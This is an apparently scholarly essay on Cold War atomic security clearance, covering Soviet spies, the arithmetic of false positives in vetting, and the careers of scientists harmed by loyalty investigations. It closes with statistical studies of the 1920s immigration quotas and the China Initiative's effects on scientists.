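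Of the five spies in the table, only Fuchs was foreign-born. The Army gave its closer check mainly to recent arrivals from abroad, so the four Americans were less likely to get it. Five cases are too few to show whether immigrants were more or less likely to spy, and any comparison would also need the number of immigrants on the project. In 1951, however, the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy called Fuchs the most damaging spy "in the history of nations".

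### Spying under the AEC

All five men had left the American project by the end of 1946, just before the AEC took it over, so the new system had few opportunities to catch them. The AEC missed one in November 1947, when Fuchs, who was still spying, returned to the United States for a conference on which atomic secrets to declassify. A British scientific office in Washington asked the AEC to clear him, and the agency's general manager, Carroll Wilson, did so by letter. The FBI later found no record that the AEC had asked it to investigate Fuchs or even check his name. The AEC had apparently taken the word of the British.

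Soviet intelligence nevertheless found the American programme harder to penetrate after the war. According to Alexander Vassiliev's notes from the KGB's archives, headquarters complained in 1947 that its opportunities had been "significantly cut down" because Hall, Greenglass and a source called "Godsend" had moved to other jobs. The Nuclear Museum says that Hall went on passing information about the hydrogen bomb from the University of Chicago. If so, he was probably reporting what he heard from others, since the KGB counted him among the sources it had lost.

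Clearance was only one possible reason for the decline. Klehr and Haynes attribute the three men's departures to demobilisation, which sent thousands of workers back to college or to their old jobs. The KGB had also shut down many of its American networks in late 1945, after one of its couriers, Elizabeth Bentley, went to the FBI.

No Soviet source comparable to Fuchs has come to light in the AEC's own laboratories after 1947. This is weak evidence that there was none, because Koval's role became widely known only when Vladimir Putin honoured him in 2007, and Seborer's only in 2019. The historian John Earl Haynes told Smithsonian Magazine that before the Koval case "we knew next to nothing" about the extent of the GRU's operation against the Manhattan Project.

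### What a suspicious association could reveal

Oscar Seborer's later career is the best example of the association test working against a real spy. He had been an Army technician at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, and his brothers and sister were all close to the Communist Party. After the war he took a job at a Navy sonar laboratory. In August 1949 his commanding officer recommended removing him as a security risk, but three weeks later a review board overturned the recommendation and asked for further investigation. He kept his job, moved to another Navy office, and was reported again. He could not get a clearance there, and he resigned in June 1951. He left the country a month later and eventually settled in Moscow.

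Nobody in the Navy knew that Seborer was a spy. The FBI learned it from Jack Childs, an informant in the American Communist Party, who had heard it from the lawyer who ran the Seborers. An internal FBI memo then acknowledged that the earlier loyalty investigations had found communist connections but no hint of espionage. The association test had still helped push him out of secret work, although this took almost two years.

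In 1949 the Army considered dismissing his brother Stuart from a civilian job because of Stuart's communist associations. Stuart swore that he was "vigorously and emphatically opposed to communists and communism", people who knew him vouched for him, and the accusations were all anonymous. A general dropped the case. Stuart later told the KGB that he had belonged to the Communist Party since 1938, and Klehr and Haynes conclude that he belonged to the same spy group as Oscar. His case is awkward for critics of the loyalty programme, because most critics of the Oppenheimer hearing would have called the general's decision fair.

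Fuchs, Hiskey and Koval also had left-wing associations, so officials had reason to look for such ties. The spying also did real harm. MI5 says that Fuchs's information, combined with material from other sources, helped the Soviet Union make rapid progress on what was effectively a copy of the American bomb.

But spies could adapt to the test. The lawyer who ran the Seborers advised a third brother, Max, never to join the party formally. Koval hid his years in the Soviet Union. An ordinary left-winger had less reason to take such precautions, so he may have been easier to flag than a trained agent.

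Close associations could also cast suspicion on the wrong man. Theodore Hall's older brother Edward was an Air Force major, and The Nation found in FBI files that J. Edgar Hoover wrote to the Air Force about him at least twice in early 1951. The AEC would have presumed a man with such a brother to be a security risk. But Edward became known for designing American intercontinental missiles, and the country later honoured him for that work, according to NationofChange's *One brother gave the Soviets the A-Bomb* (2022).

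### Deterrence

Supporters of clearance can also argue that its main effect was on people who never applied. A spy who expects the FBI to interview his neighbours may look for another job, and the AEC's counts would omit him, just as they omit the innocent people who stayed away.

Two of the spies may have behaved in this way. After Koval left the Army, the chemical company Monsanto offered him a job in Dayton, where he had worked on a component of the bomb. He refused, perhaps because he feared a background check, according to The Forward's *How a Jewish spy infiltrated the US atomic program*. He had another reason to be careful, because defectors were exposing Soviet networks in North America at the time, according to an account published by CrimeReads.

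Seborer's case gives more reason to think that clearance may have deterred a spy. In 1947 Moscow wanted its officers to find out whether Godsend, whom Klehr and Haynes identify as Seborer, could return to Los Alamos. On 28 May 1947 he applied for a civilian job there, and a month later he withdrew the application. Nobody knows why, but by then the law required an FBI investigation, and his family's politics gave him good reason to avoid one.

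Secrecy rules could also restrain people who already had access to secret research. In 1945 Adams tried to recruit a scientist who had worked with Hiskey in Chicago, and suggested to him that the research belonged to humanity. The scientist had some sympathy with the idea, but he told Adams that he had to respect the secrecy policy while it existed, even if he disagreed with it.

These episodes make it plausible that clearance deterred some spying, though they cannot show how much. Deterrence is a reason to keep some form of vetting, but it does not help officials decide what to do about a particular person whose file contains a warning.

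### Most people flagged would be innocent

A calculation with invented numbers helps with that question. Suppose 100,000 people need clearance and 10 of them are spies. Investigators flag 8 of the 10 spies and 2 per cent of everyone else.

Two per cent of the 99,990 innocent people is about 2,000. Investigators therefore flag about 2,008 people in all, and the share who are spies is:

8 ÷ (8 + 2,000) = 0.4 per cent

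The investigators flag about 250 innocent people for every spy, even though they catch most spies and rarely misjudge an innocent person. Innocent people far outnumber spies, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms. The investigators also miss two spies.

The result depends more on some assumptions than on others:

| Change to the example | People flagged | Spies among them | Share who are spies |
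|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No change | 2,008 | 8 | 0.4% |
| Investigators flag all 10 spies | 2,010 | 10 | 0.5% |
| Investigators flag only 4 spies | 2,004 | 4 | 0.2% |
| There are 100 spies, and investigators flag 80 | 2,078 | 80 | 3.8% |
| Investigators flag 0.2% of innocent people | 208 | 8 | 3.8% |
| Investigators flag 10% of innocent people | 10,007 | 8 | 0.08% |

Catching every spy barely changes the chance that a flagged person is guilty. Cutting false alarms to a tenth raises that chance almost tenfold, and so does having ten times as many spies. Even then, about 96 per cent of the people flagged are innocent. Broad criteria, such as having a friend with subversive interests, raise the false-alarm rate.

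The flag is still informative, because it raises the chance that a person is a spy from 1 in 10,000 before the check to about 1 in 250, 40 times as high. It would be careless to ignore that, especially if the person is about to see complete bomb designs.

Whether a 1 in 250 chance that someone is a spy justifies refusing access depends on how much damage a spy in that job could do and what the programme would lose by refusing. An official might reasonably keep a flagged person away from weapon designs while he investigates further. If he dismisses everyone who is flagged, he loses about 250 innocent employees for each spy, and some of them may be very hard to replace. The case for dismissal is weaker if he can move flagged people to less sensitive work.

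A second check can make it much more likely that a flagged person is a spy. Suppose investigators look again at the 2,008 people, using new evidence, and are as accurate as before. They would flag about 46 people, of whom 6 or 7 (about 14 per cent) would be spies. After a third round of the same quality, about 6 people would remain, and 5 of them would probably be spies. But the checks would have cleared the other 5 of the original 10 spies, so requiring more certainty before acting also means missing more spies.

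This improvement depends on each round using new evidence. The Army learned far more by following Hiskey and seeing him meet a Soviet agent than it would have from another professor's opinion of his politics. The Navy's dispute over Seborer lasted nearly two years, but it was mostly about his associations and gave nobody any reason to think he had been a spy.

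## What clearance did to scientists: careers, surveys and recruitment

An innocent scientist who came under suspicion could lose his job and sometimes be forced out of his field. The AEC was only one of several bodies that could do this to him. The historian Jessica Wang (2001), in *Edward Condon and the Cold War Politics of Loyalty*, lists the others: government departments checked their employees' loyalty, committees of Congress and of state legislatures questioned scientists in public, universities fired people who would not cooperate, and the State Department could stop scientists from travelling. In the best-known cases, most of the damage came from outside the AEC's clearance system, although people often blame that system for all of it.

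### Six careers

Edward Condon, who had left Los Alamos in 1943 partly over its security rules, became director of the National Bureau of Standards, a government laboratory, in late 1945. On 1 March 1948 the House Committee on Un-American Activities (HUAC) called him "one of the weakest links in our atomic security". One of its grounds was that his AEC clearance was still pending, which according to Wang was only because of a routine backlog at the AEC. The committee did not accuse Condon of any specific misconduct, but objected mostly to his contacts with foreigners and left-wingers and to his membership of a society that exchanged openly available research with Soviet scientists.

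The Commerce Department, which employed Condon, had cleared him of disloyalty the week before, and the AEC cleared him that July. Wang thinks the committee had political reasons for choosing him. Its chairman, J. Parnell Thomas, had fought civilian control of atomic energy, and Condon had helped draft the law that established it. Thomas was also seeking a record budget of $200,000 for his committee, twice the previous year's, and the House approved it.

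Condon stayed at the bureau until 1951, when he became head of research and development at Corning Glass Works. A review board cleared him for secret work in 1954, but a few months later the Secretary of the Navy, rather than the AEC, suspended the clearance. The suspension led Condon to give up his application and leave Corning, and he eventually returned to university teaching.

David Bohm, Bernard Peters and Rossi Lomanitz had all studied under Oppenheimer at Berkeley and joined a Communist-backed union there. According to the Nuclear Museum, their union and Communist Party activity prevented them from getting clearances for the Manhattan Project. Peters denied ever having been a party member. The Army made these decisions, before the AEC existed. After the war all three took university jobs that did not require a clearance, but Congress still investigated them.

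Princeton hired Bohm in 1947 after Henry Smyth, later the only commissioner to vote for Oppenheimer, passed on a glowing recommendation. HUAC subpoenaed Bohm in April 1949, and he invoked his constitutional right against self-incrimination. Prosecutors charged him with contempt of Congress in 1950, and a court acquitted him the next year. Princeton's president, Harold Dodds, let him go despite support from physics colleagues and students, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *A Scholar Finally Gets His Due*. Records at the American Institute of Physics show that Bohm took a chair in São Paulo in 1951, moved to Israel in 1955 and Britain in 1957, and became a professor in London in 1961.

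Lomanitz also appeared before HUAC, faced a contempt charge in 1950 and won his case. His oral history interview with AIP (2001) covers his blacklisting from academic work. Fisk University in Tennessee had dropped him in 1949, and he did manual labour for years before he could teach physics again.

Peters's trouble began with a wartime security interview in which Oppenheimer told the security officer at Los Alamos that Peters and Bohm were "truly dangerous". In June 1949 HUAC asked Oppenheimer in a closed session to confirm such remarks, and he did. According to AIP's *Oppenheimer–Condon–Peters* (2025), quotations quickly reached a newspaper in Rochester, New York, where Peters taught. A colleague of Peters later recalled that the university's president, Alan Valentine, had threatened to sue unless Oppenheimer publicly retracted his remarks.

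The University of Rochester kept Peters and soon promoted him. But the State Department made it difficult for him to travel, and his research on cosmic rays required him to work abroad. He left his secure job in 1951 because of these travel restrictions, which had nothing to do with access to atomic secrets, and took a post at the Tata Institute in India. He moved to Denmark in 1959 and ended his career as director of the Danish Space Research Institute.

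Frank Oppenheimer told HUAC in 1949 that he had once belonged to the Communist Party, which he had earlier denied. The University of Minnesota forced him to resign, as the blog post *Ugly period in American physics/politics* (2010) recounts. He raised cattle in Colorado for about ten years before returning to teaching, and later founded the Exploratorium, a science museum in San Francisco. The university had some reason to object to the false denial, but his job teaching physics did not require a clearance.

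The case of Qian Xuesen probably did the United States the most damage. Qian had come from China as a student in 1935, helped to found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, and advised the Army Air Forces on rockets. In June 1950 the Army withdrew his clearance because the FBI believed he had been a Communist in the 1930s, which he denied. He decided to go back to China, but customs officers seized his papers and the immigration service detained him for about two weeks. The service then ruled that the government could deport him as a former Communist, but other officials refused to let him leave because he knew too much. He lived under restrictions for five years, until the government let him go in September 1955 during talks with China about Americans held there. The following year he took charge of China's missile research.

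Qian had applied for American citizenship in 1949, so he may well have stayed if the Army had not withdrawn his clearance. It is harder to say how much China gained, because the Soviet Union also supplied it with missiles and engineers in the late 1950s. Qian's work for Beijing is poor evidence that the Army was right, because he began it after the United States had confined him for five years and might have behaved differently if officials had left him alone.

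These six men are well known partly because they had distinguished careers before or after their troubles. A laboratory technician who lost his clearance and became a salesman would be much less likely to have a biographer. The cases therefore show how a career could end, but not how often this happened.

Security files could also harm researchers whose work was not secret. The Scientist's *Kicking Joe McCarthy Out of the Lab* describes how the Public Health Service, the government's medical research funder, rejected applications or cancelled grants for unclassified research because the scientists' security files contained information from unknown informers. The service did not tell the scientists the charges, so they could not answer them, whereas AEC employees could at least ask for a hearing.

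### Why theorists drew suspicion

Bohm, Peters and Lomanitz were all physicists from Oppenheimer's circle, and most of the scientists who got into this kind of trouble had similar backgrounds. In *“Atomic Secrets,” Physicists, and the Cold War*, the historian David Kaiser (2007) counted more than a dozen cases against theoretical physicists between 1948 and 1954, all with some connection to Oppenheimer. He found that theorists drew more scrutiny than any other kind of scientist. The connection to Oppenheimer may explain why investigators picked these physicists, but Kaiser wanted to know why the public so readily believed that theorists were dangerous.

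He answers that people changed their minds about what an atomic secret was. Until 1948, politicians and journalists who thought there were any atomic secrets usually meant raw materials, factories and manufacturing skill. They were mostly right, because nobody could design a bomb purely by calculating from first principles. The Manhattan Project had employed more than 125,000 people at over 30 sites, and needed chemists, metallurgists and electrical engineers as much as theorists.

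The government had helped create the impression that theorists built the bomb. In August 1945 it published an official history of the project by Smyth, who could include only information that had no bearing on making bombs, which was mostly theoretical physics.

In September 1948 HUAC claimed that a "Scientist X" had given a Communist agent a complicated formula in 1943. The first Soviet atomic test and Klaus Fuchs's arrest followed within eighteen months. Newspapers and magazines now described the secret of the bomb as something a person could write down, such as a formula, a blueprint or a design principle, so people who worked with formulas seemed best placed to give it away.

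Some officials also distrusted the way theorists thought. In April 1951 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy wrote of theorists' "almost diseased yearning to remold the world". In 1956 Judge Alexander Holtzoff said he had inferred from evidence in earlier cases that the younger generation of physicists doing pure research had succumbed to communist propaganda. According to Kaiser, Holtzoff had handled the cases of all five theorists from Berkeley's Radiation Laboratory.

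The suspicion of theorists had some basis, since Fuchs was one and did enormous harm. But an investigator who concentrated on theorists would have missed David Greenglass, George Koval and Oscar Seborer. Kaiser also doubts that stolen documents were enough to build a bomb. Every other country that built one took longer than the United States had, because each still needed factories and people with practical experience.

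### Asking the scientists

Biographies also leave out people who were never accused but changed their behaviour out of fear. A few researchers interviewed such people at the time.

Walter Gellhorn, a law professor at Columbia University, spent two years researching *Security, Loyalty, and Science* (1950, reissued by Cornell University Press in 2019). He interviewed scientists, administrators, defence officials and educators. Among other things, he wanted to know whether fear of a public smear discouraged scientists from government service, and whether young scientists could get good training when they could not publish freely.

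*Too Much Security*, a review from October 1950, summarised Gellhorn's findings that officials were classifying more discoveries, scientists in different laboratories could talk less freely, and the conditions for government fellowships were growing stricter every year. Gellhorn could describe how the rules worked because he spoke to both the people who enforced them and the people subject to them. But his interviews cannot show what proportion of scientists had stayed away from secret work, or whether those scientists would have taken it without the rules.

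Committees of the Federation of American Scientists gathered information on security procedures and compiled histories of the people involved in individual cases, according to the symposium paper *Science and Security*. Scientists at Oak Ridge had begun publishing the charges against their colleagues in 1948, which let outsiders see what kind of evidence officials relied on. These files are good evidence of unfair procedure but poor evidence of how common it was, because people who felt wronged had the most reason to come forward.

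In *Security Measures and Freedom of Thought*, the social psychologists Jahoda and Cook (1952) studied how the loyalty and security programmes affected the people who worked under them. They interviewed 15 university teachers and approached 70 professional employees of more than a dozen federal agencies in Washington. Two of the employees refused to take part. One explained that he did not know whether the government approved of the study, and that an investigator might later ask him why he had participated.

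Each interview began with an imaginary case. A colleague, whom the respondent knows to be loyal, has just learned that a neighbour he is friendly with has been accused of being a communist. The colleague has an offer of a reasonably attractive job outside the government, which he would not normally take. The interviewers asked whether he should take the job, go straight to the security officers, or stay and do nothing. They then asked whether the respondent would follow his own advice, and how much support he would expect from the people in his office if he came under investigation.

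Most respondents thought that some security measures were necessary, but many had grown cautious in ways that no regulation required. One person burned old copies of a communist magazine that he or she had found while moving house. Another began taking an earlier bus to work because some regular passengers on his usual one discussed politics. A third remembered office debates, a year or two earlier, about admitting Communist China to the United Nations, but said that if anyone argued for it now, "I would not believe my ears." An employee whom investigators had cleared several times said he would stop eating apple pie if communists liked it.

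Jahoda and Cook warned that their sample was not representative. They had looked for people willing to talk for several hours and reached them through personal introductions. They also had no earlier interviews for comparison, so they relied on people's memories of how things used to be.

Respondents also did not separate the government's own programme from what private employers and politicians were doing. When asked about federal loyalty checks, one man told a story about a private company that had asked an employee to resign because his wife attended a peace meeting. Almost everyone eventually mentioned Senator McCarthy. The interviews therefore cannot show how much of the caution came from clearance rules. But officials who run a vetting programme should not expect the people they vet to judge it separately from the politics around it.

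*Morale in the Federal Civil Service*, a later paper on the same study, added that the study had concentrated on employees whose routine investigations had found nothing against them. Some of them still hid what they read and avoided certain conversations, even though they had less to fear than most.

Paul Lazarsfeld and Wagner Thielens had a much larger sample for *The Academic Mind* (1958). In 1955 their interviewers asked 2,451 social scientists at 165 colleges about political pressure, their worries and the precautions they took. Apprehension was widespread, and it was greater at the better colleges, even though administrators there defended their staff more firmly. The survey is good evidence about the political climate on campuses but only indirect evidence about atomic laboratories, because it left out physicists and chemists, and most of the teachers interviewed had no reason to apply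 for a clearance.

### Recruitment and the supply of physicists

In a talk excerpted in Suffolk University's *Prof. Kirtley F. mather, February 19, 1950* (1950), the Harvard geologist Kirtley Mather claimed that the AEC was finding it "extremely difficult" to mobilise scientists for the hydrogen bomb. He attributed this to conscience rather than clearance. He said that some scientists had informally vowed not to work on weapons, and that others had helped with the first bomb only because Germany might have built one.

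Hans Bethe's behaviour fits Mather's explanation. He declined to work on the hydrogen bomb in 1949 but joined the effort after the Korean War began, even though the clearance rules were no less strict by then.

Clearance worried some people who had no moral objection to the work. Edward Teller was strongly anti-communist, yet while considering a return to Los Alamos he wrote that the prospect of loyalty investigations disturbed him, though he did go back. The AEC's counts leave out scientists who decided against such work, but its field managers did not think clearance was holding up their programme.

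According to an account published by the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organisation, General Groves joked that after about six months of freedom scientists' "feet began to itch", and that almost all of them had come back to government research because it was so exciting. But only a minority were completely free to choose, according to the same account. Money was one reason, since the military provided 96 per cent of the funds for academic physics research in 1949 and 98 per cent in 1954, according to figures in Kaiser (2020), *Cold War Classroom*. Much of that research was unclassified, but a physicist who wanted nothing to do with the armed forces would have struggled to pay for a laboratory.

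Meanwhile, students were pouring into physics. Kaiser (2012), in *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas*, used counts of American doctorates to measure the growth. Between 1890 and 1941 the number of physics doctorates awarded each year doubled about every 13 years, and in the 1930s growth was slower still. Between 1945 and 1951 it doubled every 1.7 years. At that rate the annual number grew more than elevenfold in six years:

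2^(6 ÷ 1.7) ≈ 11.5

Physics grew faster than any other field, nearly twice as fast as chemistry and 12 per cent faster than engineering and psychology, the next fastest fields. By the mid-1950s, American universities were awarding as many physics doctorates every two years as they had between 1861 and 1929.

These figures rule out the claim that the loyalty programmes emptied the profession, but they are weaker evidence that clearance did no harm to recruitment. The count starts from 1945, after the war had interrupted many people's studies, and returning veterans then filled the universities with government help. Physics doctorates also rose rapidly in Britain and Canada just after the war, so part of the American growth had nothing to do with American policy. New physics PhDs could also teach or join a company without applying for a Q clearance.

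The growth also began well before Oppenheimer's hearing, so the early figures cannot show how students reacted to it. According to Kaiser's later figures, the number of physicists employed in the United States grew 34 per cent faster than the number of chemists and 22 per cent faster than the number of mathematicians between 1954 and 1970. If the hearing put people off careers in physics, other attractions outweighed its effect.

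His comparison with the Soviet Union is a reason to interpret this cautiously. The number of new physicists entering the Soviet workforce grew by an average of 10.7 per cent a year between 1951 and 1974, and the total number of physicists and mathematicians grew at nearly the same rate in the Soviet Union as in the United States. Soviet scientists lived under far harsher political control than Americans did. A government that spends heavily on physics can apparently attract plenty of physicists even when many of them are afraid to speak their minds.

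Total numbers of scientists also do not show who is missing. Even a thousand new graduates could not immediately have replaced someone with Qian's experience of rocket design, and the growth in doctorates did not help Lomanitz find a teaching job.

### Protests and Teller's isolation

When the Personnel Security Board found against Oppenheimer, scientists protested openly. The Federation of American Scientists reported that a petition at Los Alamos collected 282 signatures in one day and 492 within weeks, more than half of the laboratory's scientific staff. The signatories told the President that Oppenheimer's record over the previous twelve years was as good a proof of devotion to the country's security as anyone could give. At Argonne National Laboratory, another AEC site, 214 scientists signed a letter to the AEC.

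Many of these people were criticising the agency that could take away their own clearances. That so many signed suggests that fear had not silenced staff at the AEC's own laboratories, at least when a large group could act together. But most of the signers seem to have stayed in their jobs, and Los Alamos kept working on hydrogen weapons.

Scientists directed much of their anger at Teller for his testimony. When he visited Los Alamos that summer, his old friend Robert Christy refused to shake his hand. Many other physicists broke off contact with him, and Teller felt the loss for the rest of his life. His influence on the government suffered much less. He kept his clearance, helped to lead the new weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, and advised officials and presidents for decades.

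### Whether scientists stopped giving independent advice

Some critics thought the verdict would ruin scientific advice. In June 1954 the council of the American Physical Society warned that an adviser who feared later punishment might give advice that was "politically safe rather than technically valid". The federation's chapter at the University of Illinois predicted that physicists would soon have to answer for associating with Oppenheimer. Lee DuBridge, president of the California Institute of Technology and chairman of a government science advisory committee, was still worried nine months later. He said in a lecture, published as DuBridge (1955), *The American Scientist*, that scientists had escaped most of their old poverty but that "the independence is still in the balance".

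Later events contradict the strongest version of this prediction, that the hearing would end independent scientific advice. In 1954, James Killian, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began leading a secret study for Eisenhower on the danger of surprise attack, with about forty scientists and engineers. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, Eisenhower made Killian his full-time science adviser. He also moved DuBridge's former committee into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee. Its members included Isidor Rabi and Bethe, who had both testified for Oppenheimer.

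The committee gave independent advice. In 1958 Bethe led a panel on whether the United States could detect secret nuclear tests, and the committee went on to support a test ban, which Strauss and Teller opposed. The dispute resembled the one over the hydrogen bomb, with several of the same people on each side. This time Eisenhower listened to the advisers who favoured restraint, and none of them faced a hearing on their character.

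Sputnik increased the demand for scientists' advice, so the growth of the advisory committees does not show that the hearing had no effect on their members. An adviser who remembered Oppenheimer could still oppose a weapon, but he had reason to do it privately, in technical terms, and to stop once the President had decided. Nobody can count the recommendations that scientists softened or never made. The officials who chose advisers could also pass over people with awkward politics without recording why.

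Scientists also became less active in public politics. Wang argues that the Cold War brought physicists money and influence but made it risky for them to campaign for arms control, civil rights or cooperation with the Soviet Union. By the early 1950s, a scientist who openly challenged official policy could lose permission to travel or grants for unclassified research. In her 1999 book, *American Science in an Age of Anxiety*, she describes how scientists' organisations moved from public campaigns towards quiet negotiation with officials.

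The scientists had also been losing the political argument. International control of atomic energy, their main goal after the war, was failing at the United Nations by the end of 1946. According to the account published by the Los Alamos Study Group, their campaign collapsed in the spring of 1947, weeks after Truman's first loyalty order and almost a year before HUAC's report on Condon. Many scientists probably stopped campaigning because they had lost, though political pressure may have contributed, since HUAC had started investigating the scientists' movement at Oak Ridge in June 1946.

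## Statistical studies of later restrictions on foreign-born scientists

Few records from the 1950s can be used to compare scientists who needed a clearance with similar scientists who did not. Researchers have made such comparisons for other restrictions on American science, usually with a method called difference-in-differences. They measure how much an affected group and an unaffected group changed after the restriction began, then subtract the unaffected group's change from the affected group's. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the restriction, so the result is more convincing if their trends were similar beforehand.

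### The immigration quotas of the 1920s

Congress limited immigration by nationality in 1921 and tightened the limits in 1924, tying each country's quota to how many of its people had lived in the United States in 1890. Italian immigration fell by more than 90 per cent, while British and Irish immigration fell by 19 per cent. The law exempted university professors and students. The quotas lasted until 1965, so they were in force during the AEC's first two decades.

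Moser, Parsa and San (2025), in *Immigration and Innovation*, used a 1956 biographical directory of 82,094 scientists to study the effect on science. Before 1924, scientists from eastern and southern Europe arrived in numbers comparable to those from northern and western Europe, but far fewer came afterwards. If the old ratio had held, another 1,164 eastern and southern European scientists would have been working in American science by 1956. An earlier version, *Immigration, Science and Invention* (Moser and San 2019), put the number at 1,170.

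The missing scientists included an estimated 670 who would have come as students and 122 professors, although the law exempted both groups. Moser and colleagues suggest that people stayed away because the country had declared their nationality unwanted. Students may also have doubted that they could stay to work, since they could enter only to study. By contrast, of the 121 scientists from eastern and southern Europe who were already in the country and listed in the directory's 1921 edition, 95 per cent remained for the rest of their lives.

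To measure the effect on invention, the economists sorted physical scientists into 646 research fields. In 332 of these, scientists based in eastern and southern Europe had published before the quotas, and the other 314 served as the comparison. Patents by American scientists rose in both groups after 1924, but much less in the exposed fields. The regression, which compares logarithms of patent counts, gives a coefficient of −0.346, which converts to a percentage as follows:

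e^(−0.346) − 1 ≈ −29 per cent

The exposed fields therefore produced about 29 per cent fewer patents than if they had kept pace with the others. The paper's conclusion gives a loss of roughly two thirds, but its main estimates don't support so large a number.

The two groups had followed similar trends before 1924, and Canadian scientists, whose country had not adopted the quotas, showed no comparable decline in the same fields. This makes it less likely that the decline happened because the fields were running out of ideas.

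The missing immigrants would themselves have filed only about 6 per cent of the missing patents. Most of the loss came from American-born scientists. Even those who had been working in the exposed fields before 1924 went on to patent about 10 per cent less than their counterparts in other fields, probably because they had fewer people to learn from and work with. The career of the mathematician Paul Erdős shows how this could happen. American scientists made up 60 per cent of his new co-authors until the United States refused him a re-entry visa in 1954, and 24 per cent over the next nine years.

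The count of missing scientists depends on the assumption that the old ratio of arrivals would have lasted thirty years. Persecution in Germany might have changed it by driving German scientists to the United States, though Jewish scientists further east had at least as much reason to leave. The patent estimate has a different weakness, because the quotas kept out ordinary workers as well as scientists. Davison, Doran and Yoon (2025) found that the growing scarcity of labour discouraged invention in this period. If the exposed fields depended more on immigrant workers, labour scarcity rather than missing scientists caused some of their lost patents. Cornejo-Costas and Morrison compared counties and technologies and also found a sharp fall in patenting where the quotas had most effect, but their result does not separate the two causes either.

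### The China Initiative

The Justice Department began the China Initiative in November 2018 to counter economic espionage and technology theft. It considered universities especially vulnerable because of their openness, and officials believed that China was using professors and students as "non-traditional collectors" of intellectual property, according to the engineering education magazine ASEE Prism (2022). In April 2021 the FBI's director told Congress that the Bureau had about 2,000 open economic espionage cases linked to the Chinese government. By that September, prosecutors had charged only 12 people at academic institutions and convicted four, according to department figures given to the Los Angeles Times (2021). They had presented no evidence of espionage or theft in any of those four cases. Outside academic institutions, they had won four convictions or guilty pleas in 16 prosecutions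 for economic espionage or trade-secret theft.

Counts of China Initiative cases vary because the Justice Department never strictly defined one. A Bloomberg analysis of 50 indictments, carried by the South China Morning Post, found that the largest group, 38 per cent, accused academics of hiding ties to China. The best-known defendant was Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The government arrested him in January 2021 and dropped all charges a year later.

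Bloom (2022), in *The China Initiative Wasn't Racist*, called the initiative fairly successful and blamed political lobbying for its end. Some cases did involve theft. A list kept by the USC U.S.-China Institute includes a hospital researcher sentenced to 33 months in prison for conspiring to steal medical trade secrets and sell them to China. The small number of convictions is weak evidence that there were few thieves, since a government may avoid a trial to protect its secrets or methods, as the Army did with Clarence Hiskey. But the small number does mean that many innocent scientists could see colleagues facing prison over paperwork.

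The Justice Department dropped the name "China Initiative" in February 2022, citing a "harmful perception" of racial bias. A year later, the law firm Dechert argued in *Reports of the China Initiative’s “Death” May Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* that prosecutors had continued the work but shifted their focus from academics to more serious threats.

### Output and funding after 2018

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, began its own investigations in August 2018, when its director wrote to universities about undisclosed foreign funding. By July 2021 the investigations had involved at least 214 scientists at 93 institutions, and 90 per cent of the cases concerned China. Some of the scientists lost their grants or their jobs.

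In *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (2024), Jia, Roberts and colleagues compared two groups of American life scientists who led their own research. The 35,140 in the first group had written at least one paper with someone at a Chinese institution between 2010 and 2014. The 78,086 in the second had foreign co-authors only in other countries. After 2018, the number of papers by the first group in PubMed, the main medical database, fell by about 2 per cent relative to the second group's, and citations to its papers fell by about 10 per cent.

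Even if all 214 known targets belonged to the first group, they would make up only 0.6 per cent of it, so the decline must have affected people nobody had investigated. The decline was no larger at universities with publicly known cases than at others. The researchers interviewed 12 scientists, and most were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions. Several had depended on laboratories or equipment in China, or had recruited students through their colleagues there.

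The first group published about twice as many papers a year from the start, which makes the comparison less than ideal. But the researchers adjusted for past output and found no sign that the groups were already diverging before 2018. The pandemic is a more serious problem, because it may have disrupted work with China more than work with other countries. The decline began in 2019, so the pandemic cannot explain all of it, but nobody can fully separate its effect from that of the investigations in the later years. Jia and colleagues also could not tell whether the scientists' work had got worse or others had become less willing to cite it. If others were less willing to cite it, the investigations did less damage to science than the 10 per cent decline suggests.

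In *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied grants across science and engineering. They matched 6,926 scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 others with similar careers, funding and publication records. After 2018, the scientists with Chinese co-authors received 17.5 per cent less federal money a year than the comparison group. By the end of 2021, 92 per cent of them were still publishing, compared with 95 per cent of the comparison group. They counted scientists as having stopped after three years without a paper, so this gap may include people who retired or joined a company, and it does not measure emigration.

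Many scientists changed research topics. Chen, for example, moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics. On average, those who switched lost less funding, but switching did not help scientists of Asian descent or people in sensitive fields such as nanotechnology.

The study's data cover grants awarded, not applications, so the drop in funding could mean that reviewers turned these scientists down or that the scientists stopped applying. The drop also reflects everything else that changed between the two countries after 2018, not just the investigations.

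### Fear, intentions and departures

A survey suggests that some scientists may have stopped applying for federal grants. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022) questioned 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022 for *Caught in the Crossfire*. Of those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for more, and 84 per cent of that group feared legal liability for a mistake on a form. In the whole sample, 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country.

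The survey probably exaggerates the effect of the investigations, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge. They recruited respondents through Chinese-American professional associations and a campaign group formed after Chen's arrest. Scientists who felt threatened had more reason to answer, and respondents knew the survey's purpose. Two similar surveys had largely consistent results, but they too were conducted after the China Initiative had begun, with no earlier baseline and no comparison group. Respondents who felt unsafe blamed anti-Asian violence (65 per cent) almost as often as government investigations (67 per cent).

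The same researchers also used publication records to count actual departures. They looked for scientists with Chinese surnames who had published first from an American institution and later only from China. Adding up their yearly figures for all fields gives this pattern:

| Year | Scientists who moved to China | Rise over three years |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2012 | 490 | 65% |
| 2015 | 715 | 46% |
| 2018 | 1,062 | 49% |
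| 2021 | 1,490 | 40% |

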